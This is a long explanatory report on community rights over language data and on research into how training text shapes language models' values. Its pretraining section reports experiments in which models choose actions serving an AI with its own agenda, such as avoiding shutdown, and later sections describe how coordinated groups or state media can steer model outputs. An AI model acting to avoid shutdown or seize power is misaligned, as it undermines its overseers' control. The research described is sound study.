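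A discussion on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, shows how little people outside OpenAI could do once its Whisper model had been trained on Māori. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a user, mmitchell, asked for a new version with Māori taken out of the training set. Someone replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model because only OpenAI had the data, and suggested instead stopping the model from ever choosing Māori as the language of a transcript.

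That would be a poor remedy. The model would keep whatever it had learned from the recordings, and Māori speakers would lose the transcription. Anyone who downloaded Whisper could also choose not to apply the block. Even if OpenAI released a clean version, the copies already on other people's computers would remain.

A company can also pay for new recordings. In 2018 the translation firm Lionbridge offered to pay Māori speakers for recordings for a speech recognition project. 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) reports that Te Hiku objected because it thought Māori should lead such work. The speakers were adults selling recordings of their own voices, and Te Hiku had no legal means of stopping them.

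### African licences for language data

Te Hiku keeps its data closed and decides on access case by case. African researchers have tried a licence that leaves the data open to some users and sets stricter terms for others. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, starts from the complaint that standard open licences give every user the same terms, whether a student in Kisumu or a trillion-dollar company.

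The licence, known as NOODL, gives generous terms to users in Africa and other developing countries, and requires users in richer countries to share benefits with the community. In 2025, researchers at Maseno University in Kenya applied it to datasets in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya.

In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the licence sets a price for one group of users and grants free use to another. It is meant to encourage data sharing on fairer terms, so it would be the wrong licence for a ceremony. It also has an obvious loophole. If a start-up in Nairobi trains a model on the Dholuo data and an American company later buys the start-up, the buyer benefits from the data without ever downloading it, unless the licence terms still apply to the model after the sale.

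Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, treats the licence as an experiment with limits. One problem is that each new licence makes datasets harder to combine. van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, audited more than twenty families of African language corpora and found that texts under two of the most common Creative Commons licences already cannot be published in the same dataset, because one licence requires adaptations to keep the same terms and the other forbids commercial use. By van Gassen's reading, a licence that forbids adaptations even bars splitting the text into tokens. A language with five small corpora under five licences could end up with no usable dataset.

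NOODL also leaves the right with whoever made the dataset. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* summarises a forum session where Melissa Omino distinguished language communities, who keep a language alive, from data communities, who build datasets. A university department is a data community and may include few members of the language community.

### India's community data proposal

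India came closest to putting a community's right into national law. A government-appointed committee published a draft of the IT ministry's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (MeitY, 2020) in July 2020 and a revision in December. The report covered data that identifies nobody, such as soil readings, traffic flows or anonymised health records. It proposed giving communities a right to benefit from such data and a right to limit the harm it causes.

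The community would act through a data trustee, which could be a public body or a non-profit organisation with a duty of care to the community. The trustee would ask companies for the data needed to build a "high-value dataset" for a public purpose, such as crop planning. Organisations registered in India could then apply to use the dataset. A new regulator would settle disputes. PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* gives the health ministry as an example of a trustee for citizens' health data.

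The main weakness in this example is the trustee. A ministry that runs hospitals, buys software and wants a domestic AI industry has its own interests in health data, and patients can't vote it out. The committee also defined a community so broadly that almost any group with common interests would qualify. Soil readings from one field might concern the village, the district and every rice grower in the state, each with a different trustee.

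In *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, Nigam concedes that the report has substantial gaps but argues that critics should not discard community rights just because one committee handled them badly. The Wire, an Indian news site, gives a reason for such rights. Data about farming can harm a whole farming community without identifying anybody in it, and privacy law does not address that harm.

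The proposal never became law, and the government does not seem to have published a reason. Part of the reason is probably that the government withdrew a bill in August 2022 that could have included it. A parliamentary committee had recommended in 2021 that one statute cover personal and non-personal data together, but the law that Parliament passed a year after the withdrawal covers only personal data and gives its rights to individuals. It doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, which would include many forum posts. Technology companies had also objected to compulsory sharing.

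India now relies on policy for non-personal data. The IT ministry drafted a framework in 2022 for sharing the government's own datasets, and in 2025 it launched AIKosh, a platform that offers datasets to AI developers. Neither gives a community a right to refuse.

### Close to a ban on transfer

*Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports an argument by the technologist Amber Craig, made at a summit in November, that a guardian cannot sell what it doesn't own. In Māori knowledge, she said, information is a living treasure that people look after but do not own. They owe this duty to ancestors and descendants, who can't take part in a sale. This is Calabresi and Melamed's argument about harm to third parties, applied to people who are mostly dead or unborn.

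Te Hiku lets others use the data, but guardianship is not for sale, and the guardian can veto each proposed use. The law supports guardianship and the veto unevenly, as the table shows.

| Regime | Holder | Can the holder sell the right? | What binds an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCAP | Each First Nation | Not under the principles | Contract, or the First Nation's own law where it applies |
| Te Hiku's licence | Te Hiku, as guardian for five tribes | Not under tikanga | Signed agreement and control of the servers |
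| NOODL | Whoever made the dataset | Yes, in principle | Licence terms and copyright |
| India's 2020 proposal | Community, through a trustee | No provision for a sale | A statute and regulator, if enacted |

Under a true inalienability rule, a court would refuse to enforce a forbidden sale. But if a Māori speaker sold her recordings to Lionbridge, a New Zealand court would most likely enforce the contract. So custom stops the guardian from selling, but little stops anyone else. India's plan, by contrast, would have had a regulator behind it. However, it mainly offered a power to make companies share data, so a community that wanted less sharing would have gained little.

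### Who speaks for the community

Te Hiku answers to five tribes, while Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, the Māori critic Taiuru says he thinks Te Hiku had a conflict of interest when it attacked Lionbridge, since both wanted to build the same technology. He adds that no person, tribe or even Māori as a whole owns the language, and decades of campaigning and public money have gone into spreading it as widely as possible. He is also wary of recording itself, and retells a story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a gourd and uses it against her wishes.

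The best reply to Taiuru's objection treats claims over the archive separately from claims over the language. Te Hiku has a strong claim over recordings that families entrusted to it, and that claim doesn't depend on its speaking for all Māori. The request to take Māori out of Whisper is a claim about the language, and there the objection is much stronger, because a speaker in Auckland who uses Whisper for her meeting notes never gave anybody authority to remove it. The same distinction would help the invented community, whose elders can credibly refuse to let the ceremony be used but would need something like a vote to refuse on behalf of the whole language.

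The voting rule can determine the outcome. Suppose twelve families share the ceremony, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a museum's request to train a model on the tapes. The request fails 72% of the time if any family can veto it, but almost never if a majority decides. A community that regards the ceremony as sacred would choose the family veto and have to accept that one family could also block a good project.

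Members who disagree can leave and take whatever they hold themselves. A community can make rules for its members, but a cousin who has a recording on cassette hasn't signed anything, and fear of his neighbours' anger may restrain him more than any law.

Secrecy would solve the problem of outsiders, but Te Hiku warns that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own relatives. Because 84% of its tribes' members live outside the region, most would get little use from an archive they had to visit in person, though an online archive can leak. Some Māori organisations are trying to avoid that choice with their own infrastructure. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a storage network, independent of government sites, that a tribal data group is opening to Māori organisations.

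Enforcement otherwise rests on contract, which is usually easier to enforce for a service than for a licensed dataset. If a user of Papa Reo breaks the terms, Te Hiku can cut off access the same day without going to court. It can't cut off somebody who has already downloaded a dataset, and it would have no contract with a third party who received the transcripts from a user. Official support remains voluntary. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that tribal leaders published a framework for protecting Māori data in AI in October 2025 and urged government agencies to adopt it.

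### The ceremony tapes

Suppose the community copies Te Hiku, and its villages set up a jointly owned association to take custody of the tapes as guardian. The group can then exercise the right itself for as long as most people accept the association as its guardian. The elder and the teenager can both have a vote, though neither recorded anything.

The association's refusal has the same limits as the English trust's. It applies at every stage of training to tapes that never left the archive, but not to the forum posts or the Wikipedia articles. If the station once broadcast a ceremony, the association can refuse to supply a clean copy but can't control a copy that a listener taped and posted. If it chooses to license, it can ask for a fee and a part in testing, as the trustees could. Once a model has trained on a leaked tape, the association is in the same position as the people who complained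 about Whisper.

A community that builds its own model has much more control, because it picks the data and its specialists can hold back a release. Te Hiku's case is good evidence for that kind of control, but it doesn't show whether a community can shape a model's values, because a speech recogniser transcribes what people say and doesn't have to describe a custom or take a side. A community that wanted a chatbot would almost certainly have to adapt a model that someone else had pretrained.

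Keeping the tapes out of the training data would barely change a general chatbot's account of the ceremony, which comes from visitors' articles. The association could still publish a written description of the spring festival, which nobody considers private, and leave the tapes where they are.

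## Test whether the data can change the model's values

Publishing an accurate description of the spring festival helps only if models that learn from it answer differently. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams tested this kind of effect by training copies of the same model on different text and comparing their answers. The text covered immigration, animal welfare, Chinese politics and how AI systems behave, so applying the results to a minority community is an inference.

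### What remains of pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first version learned from ordinary web text, which includes many stories about AI turning on people. The second learned from the same text, but with documents about AI, about 9% of the corpus, replaced by other documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus machine-written documents amounting to about 1% of it. For one version, these documents showed AIs lying or seizing power, and for the other, they showed AIs facing the same choices and behaving well.

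The team then gave each model situations with two possible actions. One action would serve an AI with its own agenda, for example by helping it avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often each version chose that action. The machine-written documents covered the situations drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, articles | Bad choices, textbooks |
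|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked about as well on the textbook situations, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. All four versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples.

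However, one percent of a corpus is 2,500 times the community's share. A second experiment needed much less text because the team added 500 million tokens of good examples only at the end of pretraining. After post-training, that model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model that saw good examples throughout. Five hundred million tokens is still more than twelve times everything the community has written online, and the developer decides which text the model trains on last.

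The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. The team could afford only one training run per version and left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. It wrote about 2,800 good documents for each article question, and a forum is unlikely to produce that much material on whether children should have lessons in their own language.

### What example answers change

Bhatia and colleagues varied only the training that follows pretraining. They took Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that companies had already pretrained, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained copies on two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks.

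WildChat and Alpaca pushed the same model in different directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of that shift came in the first 9% of the training steps. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. The difference came from the data. When the researchers sampled the examples that touched on their test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both sets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the views in them were unintended.

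Preference judgments then changed the model's values much less. In the standard datasets, the better and worse answers in a pair usually take the same side and differ in length or tone, so they teach a model little about which side to take. But on climate change, one training method raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca did on immigration.

To test whether preference judgments could have a larger effect, the researchers built 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of something and one against it. When they marked the favourable answers as better, a training method called DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, another common method, did not change it, because PPO penalises the model for moving away from where it started. A community that supplied preference pairs would therefore need pairs whose answers disagree on substance, and the result would still depend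 on which method the developer used.

### Why both results can hold

Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers set a model's values, but they varied only post-training and say they did not study pretraining. Their finding therefore doesn't conflict with the other team's evidence that models with different pretraining still differ after training on identical example answers.

The subject matter probably explains the rest. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about dangerous or toxic user requests, while the test was about AIs that deceive or grab power. Post-training barely covered that subject, so the effect of pretraining survived. WildChat and Alpaca, by contrast, contain many examples on the topics that Bhatia and colleagues tested. This suggests that example answers decide a model's stance on the subjects they cover, and pretraining decides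 it on other subjects. The rule fits both experiments, but neither team set out to test it.

If it is right, that is fairly good news for anyone who publishes text about a small community, because few developers commission example answers about that community's customs. But post-training also teaches general habits, so a model that has learned to stay neutral on everything will probably stay neutral on the school lessons too, whatever the forum posters argued.

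A third experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through post-training. They trained one copy on roughly 3,000 machine-written documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of compassionate questions and answers. Another AI model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

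The researchers then trained both copies on 5,000 ordinary example answers unrelated to animals. They scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Five thousand examples is tiny by commercial standards; the developers of the Swiss Apertus model used 4.2 million.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted because of the order of training. They added documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant, while *Alignment Pretraining* added them beforehand. But in another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a model without post-training, and training it on ordinary example answers still cut its compassion score sharply. The amount of text looks like at least as good an explanation. They used about 5 million tokens of documents, a hundredth of the smallest amount that had a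 lasting effect in *Alignment Pretraining*.

The experiment is also weak evidence that documents teach values better than questions and answers do, because the copy trained on documents saw 27 times as much relevant text as the other. Nobody has checked the AI grader against human experts. Still, one effect survived a later round of training on ordinary example answers. The documents about animals had also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned.

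The trust that was negotiating a members' test panel should have the contract put the test after the last stage of training. Otherwise, a developer could add the community's text, show the panel a model that describes the festival well, and then lose the improvement during the rest of post-training.

### Text from governments

Some governments publish large amounts of free text in the same voice for years, which gives researchers a much larger case to study. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share of state text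 reached 24%.

The 24% is more informative than the 1.64%, because a model answering a question about a leader relies mostly on text about leaders. Similarly, the community's text is 0.0004% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, but it might be most of the corpus's text about the spring festival.

To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, further pretraining on state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the base model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the documents had made no difference. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* gives an example from the experiment. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model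 called it "an autocratic country", but after training on 64,000 state-scripted documents it called China "a democratic country".

The 80% measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so a small shift counts as much as a conversion like that one. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes a control in which the researchers trained copies of the model on general web text, which makes it possible to separate the effect of state media from that of any additional training. The effect of state media also carried over into other languages, most strongly into those with similar writing systems.

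The community has written far more than 6,400 documents' worth of text, but it can't control when a model trains on it. The researchers gave their model a concentrated batch after its main training, while a developer would normally scatter the community's documents through the whole run.

### What is only correlational

Commercial developers keep their training data private, so Waight and colleagues inferred its influence from the models' answers. They gave several commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed the phrases 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from ordinary web text. That suggests the companies had trained them on state media text. Nine human raters, who did not know which answer was which, also judged the models' Chinese answers more favourable to China's government than their English ones in 75.3% of comparisons.

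The researchers then extended the comparison to 37 countries where one language dominates. Models gave more favourable answers about a country's government when asked in that country's language than in English, and the gap was larger where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5, across 38 countries.

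Waight and colleagues describe the country comparison as correlational, and it has several rival explanations. People in a country without a free press tend to write cautiously even on their own websites, so a model could pick up favourable views from posts the government did not write. Developers may also moderate answers differently from one language to another. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region affects its training data, languages and moderation policy, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. Comparing one model's answers in two languages controls for differences between companies but not between languages. English is not a neutral baseline either, since much of what is available in English about an authoritarian government comes from its critics.

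The causal evidence therefore comes from the Llama 2 experiment, which shows that state media can shift a model's answers. It is still unknown how much of the gap in commercial models comes from state media.

A single publisher can matter a great deal in a small language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the websites of state-owned and public media against large open web corpora. These outlets supply 17.8% of the web pages in Uyghur, 6.8% in Māori and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic. Their Māori and Gaelic pages all come from editorially independent broadcasters, while more than half of their Uyghur pages come from government-controlled outlets. A radio station that put transcripts of its 5,000 hours online could plausibly become the largest single source of text in the community's language. It would then have the most influence on a model's answers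 in that language, and much less on answers in English.

### The effect of 125 Wikipedia edits

The closest match to what the community could do for itself is a campaign by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) traced the influence of 125 of the volunteers' edits across 115 articles.

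Their first method compares how training on a passage changes a model's parameters with how they would need to change to improve its answer to a question. If the two changes point in a similar direction, the method counts the passage as influential for that question. The researchers applied it to 36 edited sections and 36 other sections from the same articles, using an 8-billion-parameter model. For questions about animal welfare, edited sections made up 68% of the five most influential passages. For general questions about the same companies, such as how many stores they have, the share was 52%, about what chance would give.

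They also trained a model with only 1 billion parameters on 236 documents, then worked backwards through the training to estimate how much worse the model would do without each document. They repeated this five times, shuffling the documents each time. In every run, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare were all edits.

The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker than it sounds, because half of the 236 documents were the volunteers' edits and the other half were random Wikipedia passages about other things. Almost any text on animal welfare would have beaten those passages, even text the volunteers hadn't worked on. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of the volunteers' framing would require a comparison with animal-welfare text by other writers. One of the three researchers also belongs to the group whose edits they studied.

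Another weakness is that the study measured how well models predict text. In a final test, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random passages, then compared how well each predicted held-out text. The first was 32% better at predicting text about animal welfare, which shows that it had become familiar with the subject but not that a chatbot would say anything different to a person choosing a restaurant.

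Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the edits have already influenced the leading commercial models. Developers give Wikipedia extra weight, and the researchers estimate that each edit has only two to five times less influence on the largest models than on theirs. But that estimate compares the pretraining corpora of small and large models, while the researchers measured the influence in a set of 236 documents, half of which were edits. If each edit is 400 tokens long, and a developer triples Wikipedia's weight and goes through it three times, the edits make up about one token in 35 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

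They also point out that trade magazines and campaign groups report the same corporate promises as the edits. Models are therefore more likely to know about the promises, but the edits are less likely to be the reason.

### Familiarity and stance

Brazilek herself criticises the prediction test in a later paper, *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), because it mixes up how well a model knows a subject's vocabulary with which side it takes. Brazilek and Dunn wrote 50 questions, each with two answers that use nearly the same words about animals but reach different conclusions, and measured which answer the model assigned a higher probability.

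They then trained models on sets of 100 short passages differing in one feature of style. Passages with moral vocabulary, emotional words or confident claims made a 1-billion-parameter model favour the pro-animal answers more strongly than matching passages without them. Hedged passages and concrete sensory descriptions did the opposite. Most of these effects had the same direction in a model seven times larger, but several shrank. The effect of confident wording fell from 0.192 to 0.013 on the researchers' scale and was no longer significant. Before this training, both models already favoured the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions, so the experiment mostly shows how text strengthens or weakens a view that a model already has.

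In the Wikipedia study, the most influential edits contained specific commitments and dates, which makes sense because the study tested familiarity. That kind of text suits Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but editors would remove a sentence that called it wrong to teach the children in another language. So the community could use Wikipedia to get the date of the festival right, and make its argument about schools somewhere it is free to argue, such as the forum or the association's own site.

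### How large a group has to be

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to change what a model learns by coordinating its data. Their model is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. In their main experiment, it read nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and tagged each with IT skills.

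The group picks a signal, such as an unusual character that readers will ignore, and a target tag. Members put the signal in their résumés and give those résumés the target tag. The group succeeds if the classifier later gives that tag to other résumés that contain the signal. Hardt and colleagues proved that the success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × K × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. K combines how strongly that other data favours a different tag with how far the classifier falls short of the best possible classifier. For the best possible classifier, K is at most 1, and the calculations below use K = 1.

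If each token counts as a piece of data, the community's α is 0.000004 and (1 − α) / α is about 250,000. If one in a million of everyone else's tokens carried the signal, the guaranteed success rate would be 1 − 0.25, or 75%. A 90% guarantee would require the signal to be rarer than one token in 2.5 million. If the signal is more common than about one token in 250,000, the formula guarantees nothing.

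The size of the corpus cancels out, because the term that the formula subtracts from 1 is the amount of other people's text with the signal, divided by the group's own. The 0.0004% share is therefore less discouraging than it looks, as long as the community writes about something that few others write about.

The natural signal is the name of the spring festival, which visitors use too. A made-up word would be rarer, but nobody types one into a chatbot. Suppose 1% of the community's text, or 400,000 tokens, is about the festival. The guarantee is 75% if outsiders have written 100,000 tokens about it, and there is no guarantee if they have written 1.2 million.

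The résumé experiment matched the theory well. Across more than 2,000 training runs, fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for almost perfect success. But 100 résumés in 30,000 is about 0.3%, which is roughly 800 times the community's share of a pretraining corpus.

### Why the theorem may not apply to values

A tag is a single output that the group can name in advance, whereas a value shows up in open-ended answers to thousands of possible questions. Text with the festival's name will teach the model which words tend to follow that name. The theorem doesn't cover whether that text also makes the model respectful when a teacher asks for a lesson plan on "local traditions" without naming the festival.

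The theorem also assumes that the company trains the model once, on a mixture that includes the group's data, and then uses the result. But language models later go through post-training on data the group had no part in, and the animal-welfare experiment shows that this can quickly undo a small change.

In the basic theorem, the group's members control both the text and the tags. Hardt and colleagues show that a group can still succeed by changing only its text, though in the résumé experiment this took a few hundred members instead of fewer than 100. In post-training, the closest thing to a tag is the judgment that one answer is better than another, and the developer's staff or another model makes that judgment.

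Other people can coordinate as well. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to several groups and found that one group's data can cancel another's when the two attach different tags to the same signal. A tourist board that markets the festival as a beer garden would be such a group, probably with a bigger budget.

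Differential privacy can also be an obstacle. Developers who use this method limit how far any one example can move the model and add random noise to the training. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found that this protects individuals but makes it harder for a group to steer the model. Members who want their posts to be both untraceable and influential therefore face a trade-off.

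*Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that the theorem covers a classifier's predictions but does not show whether the group ends up better off, for example by earning more. Even if a model described the festival perfectly, the community's schools might still close.

### Adding text and withdrawing it

Most of the rights in the regimes above help people withhold data, but the experiments suggest that adding text usually does more. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples prevented far more bad choices than filtering out text about AI did, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. The team's explanation is that the filtered model had little information about the situations in the test, whereas the good examples often described an AI that considered the bad option and rejected it. By analogy, a page that rebuts the claim that the funeral rites are a folk festival could do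 more good than no text at all.

The community would find it hard to get even the benefit of filtering. The team removed everyone's writing about AI, good and bad, but the community has no right to remove the visitor's article about the ceremony.

Developers lose very little when people withdraw their data. After the team removed about 9% of its pretraining documents and refilled the corpus, the finished model's average score on seven standard tests of ability fell from 0.49 to 0.48. The Apertus developers dropped a similar share of their English text, about 8%, to respect opt-outs. Opt-outs could do more damage than the team's filter in fields where a few publishers hold most of the good text, because they remove whole websites and the filter removed one subject. But if removing 9% of the documents does so little harm, developers won't change their plans over 0.0004%.

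If the developer loses so little, withdrawing may mainly affect the people who withdraw, whom others are then left to describe. Evidence from Li and colleagues supports part of this argument. They divided state-owned and public media into outlets whose governments control what they publish and outlets that are editorially independent, such as the BBC. In English web crawls, the controlled outlets' share of pages from both groups rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The researchers attribute this to publishers blocking the crawlers.

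Some of the rise is an artefact, because Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and the labels for America's international broadcasters had just changed from independent to controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. These pages made up only about 0.2% of the English crawl in 2025. Li and colleagues also did not train models on the earlier and later crawls, so they show that the mix of text changed, but not that any model's values did. The Llama 2 experiment makes a change in values plausible, at least on the subjects that state media write about most.

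The festival figures show how the same thing would look on a small scale. Members have written 400,000 tokens and visitors 100,000, so the community has written 80% of what a model can learn about the festival. If members withdraw everything, the visitors' share rises from 20% to 100%, even though they have written nothing new.

The argument fails where outsiders have not described the subject. If no visitor has ever described the private ceremony, keeping the tapes offline prevents the model from learning about it, as the elders want. The argument is also weaker when the withheld text would have done harm, such as an old forum thread in which members mock their own customs. So the community does better to withdraw selectively, which a robots.txt file allows if the operator keeps the private threads and the public pages in separate parts of the site.

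Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so a web page can affect their answers without being in the training data. Li and colleagues tested this by giving four models documents from state media and asking them about disputed territories. The models' agreement with Wikipedia on who controls a territory fell in 8 of 16 set-ups and rose in 2, and their answers leaned towards the claims of the country that had supplied the documents. If a forum blocks search crawlers as well as training crawlers, the visitors' articles are the only pages a chatbot can find. If an association publishes its own account of the festival on an open page, a chatbot could use it within days, even if the developer finished training the model a year earlier.

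## Find out who sets values without data rights

If the association publishes a page about the spring festival, other people still decide whether a developer may train on it and how the finished model should talk about customs, and they need no right over the page to do so. China's government sets tests for training data. Developers write rules for their own models, and a few have asked the public for help.

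### China's limits on training data

Two national standards from the Standardization Administration of China took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654, sets requirements for a chatbot's training data, its answers and the service around it. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652, covers the training data in more detail.

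Under GB/T 45654, a developer must check a random sample from each source before collecting data from it. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or a published dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. After collection, the developer samples again and drops any source that is over 5%. It then filters the remaining data using keyword lists, classification software and manual checks.

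The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and content in the first four groups counts as illegal and unhealthy.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting ethnic hatred |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region or gender |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
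| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

Core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including harmony and patriotism. Screening for some of the risks protects minorities. For example, a site full of abuse about a minority community should be dropped from the corpus without any member having to complain. But the reviewer is the developer's employee and has good reason to be cautious, so they might decide that a forum thread about the closure of minority-language schools undermines national unity.

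Suppose a cautious reviewer would object to 4% of the forum's posts. That is under the limit, but if the developer checks only 100 posts, there is a one-in-five chance that the reviewer will object to six or more. The developer would then have to drop the whole forum, including the posts about the festival. The standard sets no sample size for this check.

An evaluator, who may work for the developer or for an outside body, reviews at least 10% of the sampling records. The evaluator also checks at least 4,000 training items by hand and runs software over at least 10% of the data. At least 96% of the items checked by hand and 98% of those checked by software must be clean. If one item in 250,000 comes from the community, the 4,000 items checked by hand have a 1.6% chance of including any of its text.

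The developer must also test the finished model, using questions from a bank of at least 2,000, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The standards also bar developers from collecting pages that a robots.txt file excludes, which gives the forum's operator a firmer veto than the registration guidelines do. But an evaluator checks only 100 items for violations. If 1% of a developer's pages broke the rule, a sample of that size would include none of those pages 37% of the time.

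Another rule could hurt small languages. GB/T 45652 requires at least two sources for each type of data, including text in any one language, and each source must supply at least 1% of it. If the radio station's transcripts were the only text a developer could find in the community's language, the developer would fail this test, and the easiest way to comply might be to leave the language out.

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor's compliance guide, classes GB/T 45654 as recommended, not mandatory. Providers' legal duty comes from the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which require them to uphold core socialist values and prevent ethnic, religious and other discrimination, including when they choose training data. The standard supports the filing procedure for public chatbots, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator some other way. CSET (2025), a research centre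 at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how closely companies will follow such standards while rushing to release new models.

None of this makes a description accurate. GB/T 45654 calls for developers to improve accuracy, but the benchmark is "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". If most people in the country mistake the community's funeral rites for a folk festival, a model that repeats the mistake still meets the standard. Developers must also keep a bank of questions that the model should not refuse, but the bank is meant to detect refusals, not wrong answers. It must include at least 20 questions each on subjects such as customs and ethnicity, and that minimum is too low to provide one question for each of China's 55 officially recognised ethnic minorities.

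### What became of the draft on human-like AI

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed going further for human-like services such as virtual companions. Its draft would have required developers to train on datasets that fit core socialist values and reflect fine traditional Chinese culture. Anyone could comment by email or post until 25 January 2026.

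The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), and the rules took effect on 15 July. The final text keeps the requirement on core socialist values but drops traditional culture. It is hard to say whether the community lost anything, because officials would have decided whether its festival counted as traditional Chinese culture.

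Another edit favours developers. The draft barred them from training on any user's conversations without separate consent, but the final rules protect only conversations that count as sensitive personal information.

The rules apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude question answering and education. They would cover a virtual grandmother who reminisces with adults about the festival, but not a chatbot that helps a teacher plan a lesson about it. Companies must accept complaints from the public as well as users. Those that refuse to correct a violation, or commit a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) and ordered to stop the service.

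### Rules that developers write

In 2023 Anthropic began training its Claude models with Constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewritten version. Next it produces pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair follows the principles better. Those judgments replace the preferences that people would otherwise provide.

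Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a long essay that also gives reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five people by name, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic treats the essay as the final authority, and all other training must be consistent with it. The company sought feedback from outside experts, but its announcement mentions no survey of the public.

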